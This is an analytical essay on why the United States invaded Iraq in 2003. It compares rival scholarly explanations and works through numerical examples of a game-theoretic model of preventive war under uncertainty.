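Iran's record is mixed evidence on whether the invasion curbed its nuclear program. Its enrichment plant at Natanz was already under construction when an exiled opposition group exposed it in August 2002. In October 2003, six months after Baghdad fell, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006 and had installed about 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz by late 2007 and about 8,000 by 2011.

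In a National Intelligence Estimate published in November 2007, *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. By "programme" they meant weapon design and secret enrichment, not the declared enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran could therefore have stopped that work while expanding its declared enrichment of uranium, the step that takes longest in making a weapon. The agencies attributed the halt mainly to international pressure after Iran's secret work was exposed, and did not name the invasion as the cause.

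The halt is a problem for Monteiro's argument, because if Iran had simply learned from the invasion to arm faster, its leaders should not have stopped designing a weapon just as American forces arrived next door. Perhaps they feared being next in 2003 and became bolder once the occupation had tied those forces down. That would explain both the halt and the later growth in enrichment, but so would the failure of the European negotiations and the election of a more confrontational president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, in 2005. The timing alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The 2007 judgement also came from the agencies that had been so wrong about Iraq, although by then they were stating their confidence in each claim more carefully.

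The Bush administration hoped the invasion would lead other states to give up their weapons programmes. On 19 December 2003, days after American soldiers captured Saddam, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that Libya would give up its chemical and nuclear programmes. Its envoys had first approached British intelligence about the weapons in March, just before the invasion began. An Italian official reported that Gaddafi had told Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi he would do what the Americans wanted because he had seen what happened in Iraq.

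Gaddafi had other reasons to give up his weapons programmes, some of which predated the invasion. He had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s, and in secret talks with the Clinton administration in 1999 his representatives had offered to discuss giving up chemical weapons. In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which showed him that they knew about the nuclear programme. He also had less to give up than Iran or North Korea, because much of his nuclear equipment was still in its crates. Jentleson and Whytock (2005), in *Who "Won" Libya?*, argued that the bargain worked because the United States and Britain combined pressure with real benefits and made clear that they would settle for a change of policy and leave the government in place.

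Saddam never had that assurance. This is the main difference between the two cases, and it suggests that the fear the invasion created could lead a ruler to disarm only if he believed that disarming would save him. Gaddafi did believe this, but NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow him in 2011.

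## Rival explanations of the invasion

American troops found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, so scholars had to ask whether fear of such weapons had caused the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, sorts twenty years of answers into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration wanted security after 11 September 2001 and misjudged the threat from Iraq. The other holds that the administration wanted to preserve or extend American dominance and used the threat as a pretext. Most American records remain secret, so both schools rely on the same memoirs, interviews and declassified memos, but they disagree about how far to trust these sources.

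If superior power itself led the United States to invade Iraq, another state with a similar lead might act the same way. The invasion is weaker evidence of how other dominant states would behave if it resulted from one terrorist attack and a few officials' beliefs.

### Why a state without rivals turns revisionist

In 2006 Jervis asked why the United States, which had the most to gain from the existing international order, was trying to overturn it. The dollar dominated world finance, and Washington could block most political initiatives that would harm it. Yet American leaders now believed that peace required all important states to be democracies, that they had to act preventively, and that they had to transform the international system rather than simply preserve it.

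Jervis attributes the invasion partly to opportunity. A state with no equally powerful rival to watch can turn its attention elsewhere, and the Soviet collapse had persuaded American leaders that theirs was the only political system that worked.

The other part of the explanation is fear, which dominance increases. A state with interests everywhere can be hurt by trouble almost anywhere. Once it has brought order to a large area, it worries about what lies just outside, and pushing the frontier outward creates a new one. Rome never found a stable frontier, and Britain's trading posts in Africa and Asia drew it into conquests it had not planned. Jervis thought the American frontier was ideological and ran between democracies and other states. With the Soviet Union gone, Americans also had no great danger to compare terrorism with, so terrorism seemed like a great danger, although Jervis pointed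 out that the September 11 attacks killed fewer people than car accidents do in a month.

Jervis thought that structure, meaning the distribution of power among states, could not explain the invasion alone. He described American policy as conservative from the end of the Cold War until 2001, although the United States already had no rival. He therefore also cited Bush's religious conviction and liking for sweeping solutions, and an American tradition of expecting other societies to become liberal democracies once their oppressors are gone. As before, Jervis (2009) argued in *Unipolarity* that a sole great power may seek to expand, and that its behavior depends on the particular country, its leaders and the era as well as on structure.

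Jervis's explanation is hard to refute because it includes so many causes, but it did lead him to expect that some of the impulse to transform other countries would outlast Bush, and that Americans would stop supporting such efforts once they became costly. Both expectations fit Libya in 2011, where the United States helped overthrow a government from the air but sent no army to occupy the country.

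### Monteiro's two routes to war

Monteiro asked more generally why a world with one great power has wars at all. William Wohlforth had argued in 1999 that such a world would be peaceful, because no state could hope to defeat the United States, so all would go along with it. Monteiro agreed that great powers could not fight each other when there was only one, but he thought Wohlforth had overlooked the minor powers.

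When there are several great powers, a minor power threatened by one can seek protection from another, and the dispute becomes part of the wider rivalry between them. With only one great power, no such sponsor exists. Major powers are poor substitutes because they lack the reach to defend a distant client. They also have little reason to defy the sole great power, since their own weapons already keep them safe. Serbia counted on Russian support when NATO bombed it over Kosovo in 1999, but Russia ended up pressing Serbia to accept NATO's terms.

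A recalcitrant minor power depends entirely on itself, which Monteiro calls extreme self-help. It cannot be sure what the sole great power will want next year. Some states resist anyway because the sole great power needs regional allies, and those allies have local enemies. A state whose rival is protected by the United States has little to lose from challenging the status quo. Japan in 1941, and Egypt and Syria in 1973, attacked stronger opponents because they found the status quo unacceptable.

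Under offensive dominance, Monteiro describes two routes from this position to war:

- **Demands.** The sole great power insists on a change that threatens the regime's survival, such as a new government. The regime refuses, and the sole great power, confident of winning, attacks.
- **Arming.** The regime fears an attack and tries to build up its forces, preferably with nuclear weapons. The sole great power attacks before they are ready.

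Defensive dominance can also lead to war when a minor power arms itself because it cannot be sure that the sole great power's restraint will last. It can lead to war through miscalculation too, as when Saddam seized Kuwait in 1990 believing the United States would let him keep it.

The 2003 invasion fits the route through demands well, since the final demand was for Saddam to leave, but it fits the route through arming badly, because Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Monteiro notes that Washington was convinced Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons. Still, the claim that arming provokes an attack does not explain an attack on a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro try to explain such an attack with their 2014 model of preventive war under uncertainty.

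In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Michael Beckley also objected that if the loss of sponsors drives minor powers to seek nuclear weapons, new programmes should have multiplied after the Cold War. He found none that had started since 1991, and the states that Monteiro discusses had all begun theirs earlier. Syria may be an exception, since it was secretly building a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

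### How often great powers fight

Monteiro supports his argument with figures on wars between states since 1816. He counts in great-power years, so five great powers over ten years count as fifty.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of these, years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving great powers | 33 | 3 | 4 |
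| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |

The last column covers only one country, the United States, over 22 years and four wars: Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003. Afghanistan accounts for eleven of the thirteen years at war, and the whole Iraq War falls within those eleven. The figure would therefore still be 59 per cent if the United States had never invaded Iraq.

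Wohlforth (2012) observed that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq soon became campaigns against insurgents, in which the United States fought alongside new national governments. By his estimate, these campaigns produced well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. Monteiro's theory concerns pressures between states, so it does not obviously explain these campaigns. The United States was at war with another government in only four calendar years (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003) out of 22, or 18 per cent, the same share as before 1946.

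The counting method also exaggerates the change. The Cold War figure averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which fought fewer wars against other states. The United States was at war in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, or thirteen of the 44 years (30 per cent). Each great power started or joined wars less often before 1946, but there were more great powers. The world had about 25 wars involving great powers per hundred calendar years in that period and 18 after 1989.

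Wohlforth's larger objection was that by almost every other measure, including the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one, the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful on record. He called Monteiro's measures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" Both could be right, since a dominant state can fight often even when there are few wars overall. Monteiro thought the period was too short to test his theory and offered the wars of those years as illustrations.

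### Threat, liberal aims and self-deception

Miller (2010), in *Explaining Changes in U.S. Grand Strategy*, attributed these changes to the distribution of power and the level of threat. In his model, four approaches to security always compete in Washington. Realists care most about the balance of power and liberals about how other states govern themselves, and each outlook has a defensive and an offensive form. Realism tends to prevail when great powers are roughly equal, while a dominant state is freer to pursue liberal aims. A serious threat makes the offensive form more likely to prevail. The United States of the 1990s, dominant and fairly safe, therefore undertook limited humanitarian interventions. After 11 September it turned to what Miller calls offensive liberalism, a willingness to spread democracy by force.

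This accounts for the timing better than Monteiro's theory does, because the distribution of power hardly changed between 1998 and 2003 but the sense of threat did. The explanation works only if democracy was a real aim of the war. Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, doubts this, since the pre-war documents refer more often to a stable and law-abiding Iraq than to a democratic one. He thinks the administration began to stress democracy only once the war was under way. This is slightly too late, because Bush argued for spreading democracy in a speech in February 2003, before the invasion. Bush probably wanted a democratic Iraq, but this does not show that he would have gone to war to get one.

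Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, focused on what the American and Iraqi governments believed. He accepted that Iraq had a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described, since Saddam could not make Washington believe that he would stay disarmed. But Lake thought nobody could have solved it, because Bush's advisers already regarded Saddam as uniquely evil, and because Saddam had to address Iran and his enemies at home at the same time as the United States. Lake also argued that Washington and Baghdad had deluded themselves, whereas in Fearon's account governments lack information because their opponents have reason to hide it.

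Lake also criticised bargaining theory for leaving out the cost of governing a defeated country, which the Bush administration had left out too. Writing on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, he suspected that officials had deliberately avoided a realistic estimate because it would have lost them public support. If so, they were deceiving the public rather than themselves, and the omission is poor evidence of cognitive bias.

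Lake concluded that scholars needed a new behavioural theory of war, based on how people actually think. He has not abandoned bargaining theory, and Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, still describe war as a failure of bargaining. Debs and Monteiro replied to him on Duck of Minerva that one can explain the invasion without assuming either side was irrational.

Self-deception helps to explain why the war looked easy and why the inspectors' findings made so little difference. It is less helpful in explaining why the Bush administration considered an invasion at all, since Clinton's officials also thought the worst of Saddam but did not invade.

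### Would another president have invaded?

If Bush's beliefs caused the war, a president with different beliefs might have avoided it. The political scientist Frank Harvey examined this in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2012) by supposing that Al Gore, Clinton's vice president, had won the 2000 election. He concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Gore had voted for the 1991 war as a senator, and he would have faced Saddam with the same faulty intelligence and the same frightened public. Harvey expected Gore to seek a vote in Congress, a UN resolution, and inspections backed by the threat of force, as Powell and Blair urged Bush to do, and each step would have made it harder to back down.

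Harvey argued against the popular view that neoconservatives caused the war. They belonged to a loose movement that wanted the United States to keep its dominance and use it to spread democracy, and Paul Wolfowitz was the best known of them in the administration. According to Stieb, Harvey thinks they lost most of the arguments over Iraq before the invasion, and that blaming them excuses the many other people who supported it. The large majorities in Congress are good evidence of that wider support.

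Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist who studies how leaders' beliefs affect military interventions, took the opposite view of Gore in a comment on the blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that he might have decided the war was too expensive. Gore thought nation-building was essential and would have included its cost, whereas Bush disliked it and did not count it as part of the war. In September 2002 Gore also criticised Bush's plans for Iraq as a distraction from the fight against al-Qaeda, although as an opponent of the president he had reasons to say so that he would not have had as president.

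Harvey's argument is strongest for the winter of 2002–03, when the United States had already threatened Iraq and was moving an army to its border. It is weaker for the previous winter, because neither the inspections nor the UN's role explains why Bush turned from Afghanistan to Iraq. Gore might well have followed the same steps to war, but he would first have had to make that turn himself.

### War as a display of power

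Butt argues that the United States fought mainly so that others would see it win. Before 11 September, he says, other states took American power for granted and did not challenge it, a condition he calls generalised deterrence. Then a small group of men with box cutters destroyed some of the best-known symbols of that power. In his view, the United States had to defeat someone to restore its reputation, and even a very favourable settlement would not have been enough, because only a war shows everyone what a state can and will do.

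Attacking Afghanistan was not enough to impress anybody, because the country was too weak and the attack was ordinary retaliation. Iraq had a larger army and had defied the United States for a decade, but it was isolated and sure to lose.

Butt's best evidence comes from what officials said in private. On the evening of 11 September, Rumsfeld said the United States needed to bomb something besides Afghanistan to prove it was "big and strong". A week later Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, warned him that attacking only the smallest sponsor of the terrorists might look like "a sign of weakness rather than strength". At the end of the month Rumsfeld proposed to Bush that the United States aim for new regimes in Afghanistan and "another key State (or two)" that supported terrorism.

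Butt also argues that no Iraqi offer could have prevented the war. Between December 2002 and March 2003, intermediaries told Washington that Saddam would let several thousand American troops or FBI agents search the country, and would make concessions on oil and the Middle East peace process. Washington rejected these offers. It also gave the UN inspectors little help. The CIA's director, George Tenet, named about three dozen suspected sites, and the inspectors found no weapons at any of them. Butt asks why a government that truly feared Iraq's weapons would have done so little to find out about them peacefully.

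This is a strong objection to taking the administration's speeches as proof of its motives, since they were part of a campaign to win support. But the private memos do not show that security was a pretext. In his memo from the end of September, Rumsfeld wrote that a key war aim was to make states stop supporting terrorism. He wanted to frighten other governments to prevent another attack, so the memo supports both schools. In July 2001, before the attacks that Butt thinks created the need for a display, he had warned in another private memo about a Saddam with nuclear weapons.

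Lake rejected the reputational motive. He doubted that the administration would have valued a show of force at more than the $50 billion it expected to spend, since the United States had already won in Kuwait and Afghanistan. Butt replies that this is only an assertion, and that Afghanistan had been too easy to count as a show of force. Butt's argument is stronger, because $50 billion was less than half of one per cent of a year's American GDP. He offers his own thesis only as an explanation of one case, and accepts that future research may still support the preventive motive.

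### Fear, power and hubris

The historian Melvyn Leffler interviewed many of the officials for *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), and he treats fear as their main motive. They had visited the ruins in New York and met the families of the dead, and they dreaded having to do so again. Their country's power let them act on this fear, and they also wanted to keep their freedom to use that power in future. Hubris made them overestimate what an invasion could achieve and neglect what would come after it. Leffler rejects the idea that Bush went to war to make Iraq democratic.

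In Leffler's account, which Stieb summarises, Bush was still undecided in the autumn of 2002. He threatened Iraq to see whether he could disarm it with Saddam still in power, knowing that this might mean no war, and decided to invade only in January 2003. Michael Mazarr finds that the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by December 2001, though it had made no formal decision. Stieb sides with Mazarr, partly because Bush set such a high standard for the inspections that they were almost bound to fail.

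Interviews are both a strength and a weakness here, because officials whose war went badly have a reason to remember it as a reluctant last resort. But in their memoirs, Tenet doubted that the weapons were the main cause of the war, and Scott McClellan, a White House press secretary under Bush, concluded that removing the danger from Iraq was mainly a means of reshaping the Middle East.

New documents may not settle the dispute. On 11 October 2001 Tony Blair wrote to Bush that they needed to "deal with Saddam" and could devise a strategy for it later. Butt reads the letter as showing that the two men had already agreed on regime change, while Leffler reads it as showing that neither was in a hurry to fight.

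### Why Iraq, and why 2003?

If Iraq had produced complete records and satisfied every inspector in February 2003, the outcome would have depended on which explanation is correct. The explanations also imply different things about what the secret American records contain.

| Main cause | If Iraq had proved that it was disarmed | What private records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Fear (Leffler) | Probably no war for the time being | Real alarm about the weapons, and serious debate about leaving Saddam in power |
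| Display (Butt) | War anyway | Little interest in the weapons, and much in how other states would react |
| Offensive liberalism (Miller) | War still attractive, because the dictatorship remained | Early and detailed plans for Iraqi democracy |
| Self-deception (Lake) | War likely, because officials would have suspected a trick | The same certainty as in public, and quick dismissal of contrary evidence |

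Events came fairly close to providing this test. By early March the case for an Iraqi nuclear programme was collapsing, yet Washington did not slow its move toward war. That counts against fear of the weapons as the only motive, but it fits explanations based on display and self-deception equally well. The administration's poor preparation for governing Iraq counts against offensive liberalism, unless officials assumed that democracy would develop by itself, as Jervis thought they did.

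The international balance of power explains how the war was possible. Stieb finds that both schools agree the end of the Cold War was an essential precondition, since it is hard to imagine the United States invading a Soviet client to change its government while the Soviet Union existed. In 2003 no other state could protect Iraq or punish the United States severely for attacking it.

Structure explains much less about why the United States chose Iraq. Iran, Syria, Libya and Cuba also lacked a great-power sponsor and the means to deter an attack. Iran did more to support terrorism than Iraq, and North Korea had a more advanced nuclear programme. Iraq stood out because of its history with the United States, which included an unfinished war, a decade of sanctions and air strikes, and an Act of Congress calling for its government's removal. Congress had passed no such law about Iran or North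 Korea.

The timing of the invasion is even harder to explain. The United States had no rival in 1991, 1998 or 2003, so the absence of a rival cannot explain why its policy changed. Stieb suggests that the pursuit of dominance may explain why the United States chose Iraq, and that fear after 11 September may explain why it acted when it did. Monteiro can account for the timing only by treating the move to offensive dominance in late 2001 as a choice, which he describes as a reaction to the attacks.

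Monteiro concedes that his theory "does not predict which states will become involved in conflicts" and that a full explanation of any war must include the decisions that made bargaining fail. Wohlforth's description of the American interventions as "permitted but not dictated by unipolarity" fits Iraq well, but it slightly understates the role of dominance, which also made the war look easy and, if Jervis is right, made a weak and distant state look more dangerous than it was. Even so, few scholars in either school think the United States would have invaded Iraq without the attacks of 11 September.

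## A model of preventive war under uncertainty, 2014

Iraq had no nuclear programme in 2003, so the United States had no power shift to prevent. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argued in *Known Unknowns* that a government could still attack such a target without being foolish or deluded. They used a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how two governments each choose their best action while anticipating the other's.

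Fearon had treated the coming power shift as something that happens on its own, as when one country's economy outgrows another's. A shift caused by nuclear weapons is different, because a government must decide to build them, pay for them and wait years. It may never start if it expects an attack before it can finish. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from such decisions, which a strong state may be able to deter.

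### How the model works

The two players are a dominant state and a weaker target. They move in this order:

1. The target decides whether to invest in new weapons. It pays at once, but the weapons are not ready until the next period.
2. The dominant state receives a signal about that decision, which it cannot see directly. If the target is arming, the signal may reveal it or may miss it.
3. The dominant state either attacks or offers a peaceful division of whatever the two are disputing.
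4. If the dominant state makes an offer, the target accepts it or fights.

Both sides know the costs, the odds of victory and the accuracy of the signal, but only the target knows whether it is arming. Each wants as much of the disputed prize as it can get, and war is costly for both. If the target arms and escapes attack, it will have better odds in any later war, so the dominant state will have to offer it more from then on. Debs and Monteiro also study a version in which the two sides face these choices repeatedly, with no fixed end.

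If the dominant state always sees what the target is doing, and a war would harm it less than the power shift would, the target knows that arming will bring an attack before its weapons are ready. It therefore does not arm, and the dominant state has no reason to attack. Peace holds however large the potential power shift is, and a larger shift even helps because it makes the threat of attack easier to believe.

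If the dominant state might miss signs that a target is arming, the target may try to finish its weapons in secret. The dominant state knows this and may attack without proof. Debs and Monteiro call an attack on a target that was not arming "mistaken" rather than accidental, because the attacker knew it might be wrong. In their model, such mistakes become more likely as preventive war becomes more effective.

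### A simplified example

The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out the bargaining over terms. Arming costs the target 1 and brings it 10 if no attack comes. An attack costs it 10 whether or not it was arming. The target's possible results are:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target does not arm | 0 | −10 |
| Target arms | 10 − 1 = 9 | −10 − 1 = −11 |

The dominant state loses 100 if the target completes its weapons. It loses 20 by going to war, which always prevents their completion. It therefore attacks whenever it detects arming. Its detection produces no false positives.

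If the dominant state attacks only when it has evidence, a target that arms gets −11 with probability *d*, the chance of detection, and 9 otherwise, which averages 9 − 20*d*. A target that does not arm gets 0, so it does better by arming only if *d* is below 0.45. Above 0.45, the target does not arm, the dominant state knows this, and there is no war, even if detection is imperfect.

At 20 per cent detection, the gamble is worth 9 − 4 = 5, so the target would arm if it expected to be attacked only when there was evidence that it was arming. Anticipating this, the dominant state would attack without waiting for evidence. But a target that is certain it will be attacked has no reason to pay for weapons, and if it never arms, the dominant state has no reason to attack. The only stable outcome is therefore for both sides to act unpredictably.

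Let *a* be the chance that the dominant state attacks without evidence. The target's average results are then:

- not arming: −10*a*
- arming: 0.2 × (−11) + 0.8 × [9(1 − *a*) − 11*a*] = 5 − 16*a*

The two are equal when 6*a* = 5, which makes *a* about 0.83. The target would always arm if an attack were less likely than that, and never arm if it were more likely. Modest improvements in intelligence make little difference. The same calculation gives 0.90 when the dominant state detects no arming and 0.50 when it detects 40 per cent of it, and the attacks stop when it detects 45 per cent.

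The share of mistaken attacks depends on how much the dominant state loses by waiting and by going to war. Let *r* be the chance that a target is arming when the dominant state has seen no sign of it. The dominant state then loses 100*r* on average by waiting and 20 by going to war. It is willing to do either only if these losses are equal, so *r* must be 0.2, and 80 per cent of its attacks without evidence hit a state that is not arming. If the loss from war is only 5, *r* falls to 0.05 and 95 per cent of these attacks are mistaken.

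Lowering the cost of war deters the target from arming, so it arms about 6 per cent of the time instead of 24. But the dominant state will also attack on much weaker suspicion. The two effects cancel out, so it attacks as often as before and is mistaken more often. Making the war less reliable has the opposite effect. If a war costing 20 stopped the weapons only half the time, the dominant state would need a suspicion of 40 per cent to attack, and 60 per cent of its attacks without evidence would be mistaken.

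In this example, as long as the cost of war is below 100, it does not change how often the dominant state attacks without evidence. In the full model, Debs and Monteiro find that war also becomes more likely as its cost falls relative to the power shift.

Uncertainty hurts both sides. At 20 per cent detection, the dominant state loses 20 on average and the target loses 8.3. Both would lose nothing if detection rose above 45 per cent. An innocent target should therefore want its enemy to have good intelligence about its weapons.

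### Iraq and North Korea

Debs and Monteiro think Iraq fits the conditions for a mistaken war. American leaders expected to win easily, as they had in 1991, and believed that a nuclear-armed Saddam would be safe from any outside attempt to overthrow him. Debs and Monteiro judge that the expected cost of invading Iraq was orders of magnitude smaller than the expected cost of deterring a nuclear Iraq, let alone deposing its leader.

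The model also offers an explanation of the war's timing. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders less confident of detecting threats and led them to expect more damage from an Iraqi bomb. The effect is like that in the example, where a fall in the perceived chance of detection from 50 to 20 per cent turns a secure peace into a probable war, even though the target has done nothing new.

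This explanation relies on a questionable inference, because the intelligence agencies' failure to stop a plot by nineteen hijackers was weak evidence that they would miss a centrifuge plant. Their failure to find Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 was much better evidence, but it was ten years old. Debs and Monteiro think the invasion applied Cheney's one per cent doctrine, but the doctrine fits their model poorly, because a government in the model weighs a 1 per cent suspicion as 1 per cent rather than as a certainty.

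North Korea had a real nuclear programme, and the United States did not attack it. Debs and Monteiro give two reasons. North Korea could inflict terrible damage with conventional weapons, and had threatened to use them to turn Seoul into a "sea of fire". A North Korean bomb would also change less than an Iraqi one, because the United States already had few good military options against North Korea.

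Suppose that the dominant state would lose 80 from war and only 50 from the power shift. It will not attack even if it has proof that the target is arming, so the target can arm openly and gain its 9. Better American intelligence would have made no difference when North Korea did roughly this in the winter of 2002–03, expelling inspectors and openly restarting its reactor.

The first reason is more convincing than the second. A bomb gave North Korea new ways to threaten Japan and, eventually, the United States, and the country could sell what it made. But the losses expected in a war with North Korea may alone explain American restraint. The comparison also answers Lake's objection that uncertainty and broken promises are too common in world politics to explain why the United States chose Iraq. They are common, but the losses expected from acting on them vary. Even so, the comparison does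 not show that fear of weapons caused the Iraq War, because a government looking for an easy victory to display its power would also have preferred Iraq.

Evidence from other countries is consistent with this. Schub's *Unfair Fights* examined pairs of states in which one was likely to gain power relative to the other, including 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes. Moving from a fairly even balance of power, like that between Egypt and Iraq, to a lopsided one, like that between the United States and Iraq, raised the estimated chance of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16 per cent. Schub argues that a state loses less by fighting a weak opponent, so a smaller power shift is enough to make war worthwhile. He warns that the result could be misleading if the balance of power also affects which states start to gain on their rivals.

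Debs and Monteiro did not think the model favoured preventive war in general. In 2013 they used the same comparison of costs to argue against attacking Iran.

### Were American officials uncertain?

Lake had argued in 2010 that the failures of information before the war were self-inflicted. When *Known Unknowns* appeared online in 2013, he replied that its argument depended on a doubt that nobody in Washington had felt. The whole administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, he wrote, so officials acted as if they had full information, though it was wrong. He thought bargaining theory could explain neither this conviction nor Saddam's failure to give in when war was almost certain.

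In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argued that officials were unsure whether Iraq was arming, and that their problem was that they could not rule it out or count on detecting a later attempt in time. Debs and Monteiro accepted that a full history of the war would include misperception and Saddam's wish to keep Iran guessing, but they denied that these were causes, because their model produces a war without them.

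That last step does not follow, because even if sensible governments could have fought this war, these two governments may not have been sensible.

Lake is right about chemical and biological weapons, because the agencies and political leaders were nearly certain that Iraq had them. On nuclear weapons the agencies disagreed in writing, so the model had real uncertainty to describe. His objection still has force there, because the model requires suspicions to be accurate. In the example, the dominant state attacks when it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its target is arming, and 20 per cent of the targets it suspects are arming. If officials believed that the chance was 90 per cent when the evidence supported 20, they might make the same decision, but the model would not explain their belief. Debs and Monteiro concede that the administration set an "exceptionally high standard"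 for evidence that Iraq was disarmed.

Lake has since described a possible middle way. Lake and Wan see doubts about leaders' rationality as the main challenge to bargaining theory, but note that many scholars respond to these doubts by studying leaders' own incentives. A war may benefit the leaders who choose it even if it is a bad bargain for their country. For Iraq, this would mean asking whether officials stood to lose more from a second terrorist attack that they might have prevented or from a costly occupation.

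The model also takes the fear of a nuclear Iraq as given. In the example, the result depends almost entirely on the 100 that the dominant state expects to lose from a power shift. If that figure were 15, a war costing 20 would never be worth fighting, even against a state caught building a bomb. Debs and Monteiro acknowledge that their approach cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would change so much. The United States had lived with Soviet and Chinese nuclear weapons for decades, and critics of the 2002 National Security Strategy had argued that deterrence could work against Saddam too. People who disagreed about the war often disagreed about how much the United States would lose if Iraq got the bomb, and the model cannot settle that question.

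### What inspections could have changed

William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate in political science, objected in 2013 that Debs and Monteiro had overlooked how inspectors raise the cost of arming. Inspectors do this, as well as providing information, because they watch the places where a government could build weapons most cheaply. In the example, with a 20 per cent chance of detection, arming brings the target an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 before the cost of its weapons. If inspectors raised that cost from 1 to more than 6, the target would not arm, even if the chance of detection stayed the same.

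Spaniel added that the dominant state can also offer the target concessions to keep it from building a bomb. A bomb is useful partly because it brings better terms, so a target that already has those terms gains little by building one. In the example, a concession worth 9 would be enough even if the dominant state could not detect a weapons program, since weapons would then add only 1 and cost 1 to build. The dominant state would be better off if it gave up less than the 20 it otherwise expects to lose.

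Spaniel thinks this kind of bargain became possible in February 2003. Saddam had obstructed inspectors before and suffered only occasional bombing, but 100,000 American troops in Kuwait convinced him that this threat was real. Blix later recalled that Iraqi officials became "almost frantic" in their efforts to supply documents and find people for his teams to interview. Spaniel argues that a government whose problem was a lack of information would have used this opening, but the Bush administration ignored it.

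Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix's reports to the United Nations remained ambiguous until the war began, and that he wrote his memoirs with hindsight. They added that even if the United States had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, it might have attacked for fear of failing to detect a later one.

The first half of this reply is weak. Debs and Monteiro identify a nuclear Iraq as the main American concern, but ElBaradei, not Blix, ran the nuclear inspections, and his report of 7 March was unambiguous. The second half is stronger, since inspectors can leave and governments can change their minds. But it would justify attacking almost any hostile state that lacks nuclear weapons and is easy to invade. It also depends on whether monitoring would keep working rather than on what Iraq was doing, and Blix was planning for monitoring to continue.

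### When disarming buys no safety

Debs and Monteiro say that scholars can still debate whether Iraq's weapons were the real motive for the war or a useful political argument. Their conclusion about transparency depends on the answer. In the model, the dominant state does not want to attack a target it knows is unarmed. But if the dominant state wants the regime gone regardless of its weapons, proof of disarmament may not bring peace.

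Suppose, in the example, that the dominant state gains 12 from removing the regime, whether or not the target is armed. A war that costs 20 now has a net cost of 8, so the dominant state will attack on a suspicion of only 8 per cent. At that level of suspicion, 92 per cent of its attacks without evidence will be mistaken. It will still leave alone a target that it knows to be unarmed. But if removing the regime is worth 25, the dominant state gains 5 even by invading a country that it knows to be unarmed, so perfect detection would not prevent the war.

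The target's reasoning also changes. If the dominant state attacks only when it has evidence of arming, the target does better by arming when its chance of escaping detection is above 55 per cent. If an attack will come sooner or later regardless, an unarmed target loses 10, while a target that arms gets 9 if it finishes in time and −11 if it does not. Arming is then the better choice if the chance of finishing is above 5 per cent. A policy of regime change can therefore lead the target to start the weapons programme that the policy is meant to prevent.

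Debs (2024) has since noted, in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, that if the United States gains from war itself, Iraq will expect an attack whatever it does, and may as well obstruct the inspectors. He doubts, though, that a strong state's unreliable promises would cause a war by themselves when the two sides can bargain, because a weaker state that expects further demands later can ask for more now to make up for them. In his newer model, war comes from the strong state's hope of crushing its opponent so that it never has to concede anything again. This fits Iraq, where the United States could hope to end more than a decade of sanctions and air patrols by removing Saddam.

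Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a threat works only if the target believes it will be punished if it defies the threat and spared if it complies. Military superiority makes the punishment more believable but the assurance less so, because a state that can win easily today can come back with a new demand tomorrow. They think a strong state can offset this with a record of keeping its bargains.

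They tested the idea in 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some were told that China was the stronger power in the region, and some that it had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam. Chinese superiority made China's threats more believable and its promises less so, while a record of restraint made its promises more believable. Members of the public reading about a hypothetical dispute are a poor substitute for a dictator facing invasion, but the experiment separates the effects of power from those of reputation, which is almost impossible with historical cases.

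Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, uses recordings of Saddam's meetings to show that he came to see punishment as unavoidable. As early as August 1991, Saddam told his advisers that it was a mistake to think they could reduce the damage by acting in a certain way. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its weapons sites, expecting this to end sanctions, but it did not. In 1998, shortly before he stopped cooperating with the inspectors, Saddam complained that Iraq had carried out 95 per cent of what the UN wanted and might spend ten years on the rest. He said of the weapons, "We have nothing; not even one screw".

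Iraq's truthful disclosures also made it look guilty, which in the model never happens to a target that is not arming. After Hussein Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq admitted to much more past work on biological weapons than inspectors had suspected. The CIA concluded years later that this had been a real attempt to come clean, but at the time it strengthened the belief that Iraq was a skilled deceiver with more to hide. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes the resulting trap, in which both further revelations and continued denial made relief from sanctions unlikely. Saddam's government also had trouble getting its own officials to carry out its policy.

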